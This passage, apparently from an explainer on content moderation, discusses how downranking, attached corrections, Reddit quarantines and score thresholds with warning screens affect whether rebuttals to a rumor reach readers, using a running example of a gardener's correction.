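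These measures do little to help rebuttals spread if the platform applies them to the wrong post. If it ranks a gardener's correction lower, fewer neighbors who believe the rumor will see it, and the gardener may never find out why. To help rebuttals spread, the platform could leave the gardener's post alone and attach a correction to the group's post, as Community Notes does. Allowing reposts only with a comment would let neighbors add that the claim is false, but supporters could add praise.

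Most of the evidence on reduced visibility comes from studies of whole communities. Hickey and colleagues cite two studies that found less activity by new users after Reddit "quarantined" groups, which makes them harder to find. They also cite research in which members of a pro-Trump group shared more low-quality links after Reddit quarantined and later banned it. Limiting a group's reach may therefore keep newcomers away without improving the behavior of existing members.

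In the example with 10,000 posts, the platform could remove only those scoring at least 0.9 and put a warning screen over those between 0.5 and 0.9. It would then remove 25 rebuttals instead of 200. The screens would cover 175 rebuttals and 2,375 hateful posts, and human moderators could check those 2,550 posts instead of all 10,000. Moderators would make mistakes too, but until they reviewed the gardener's correction, anyone willing to click could still read it.
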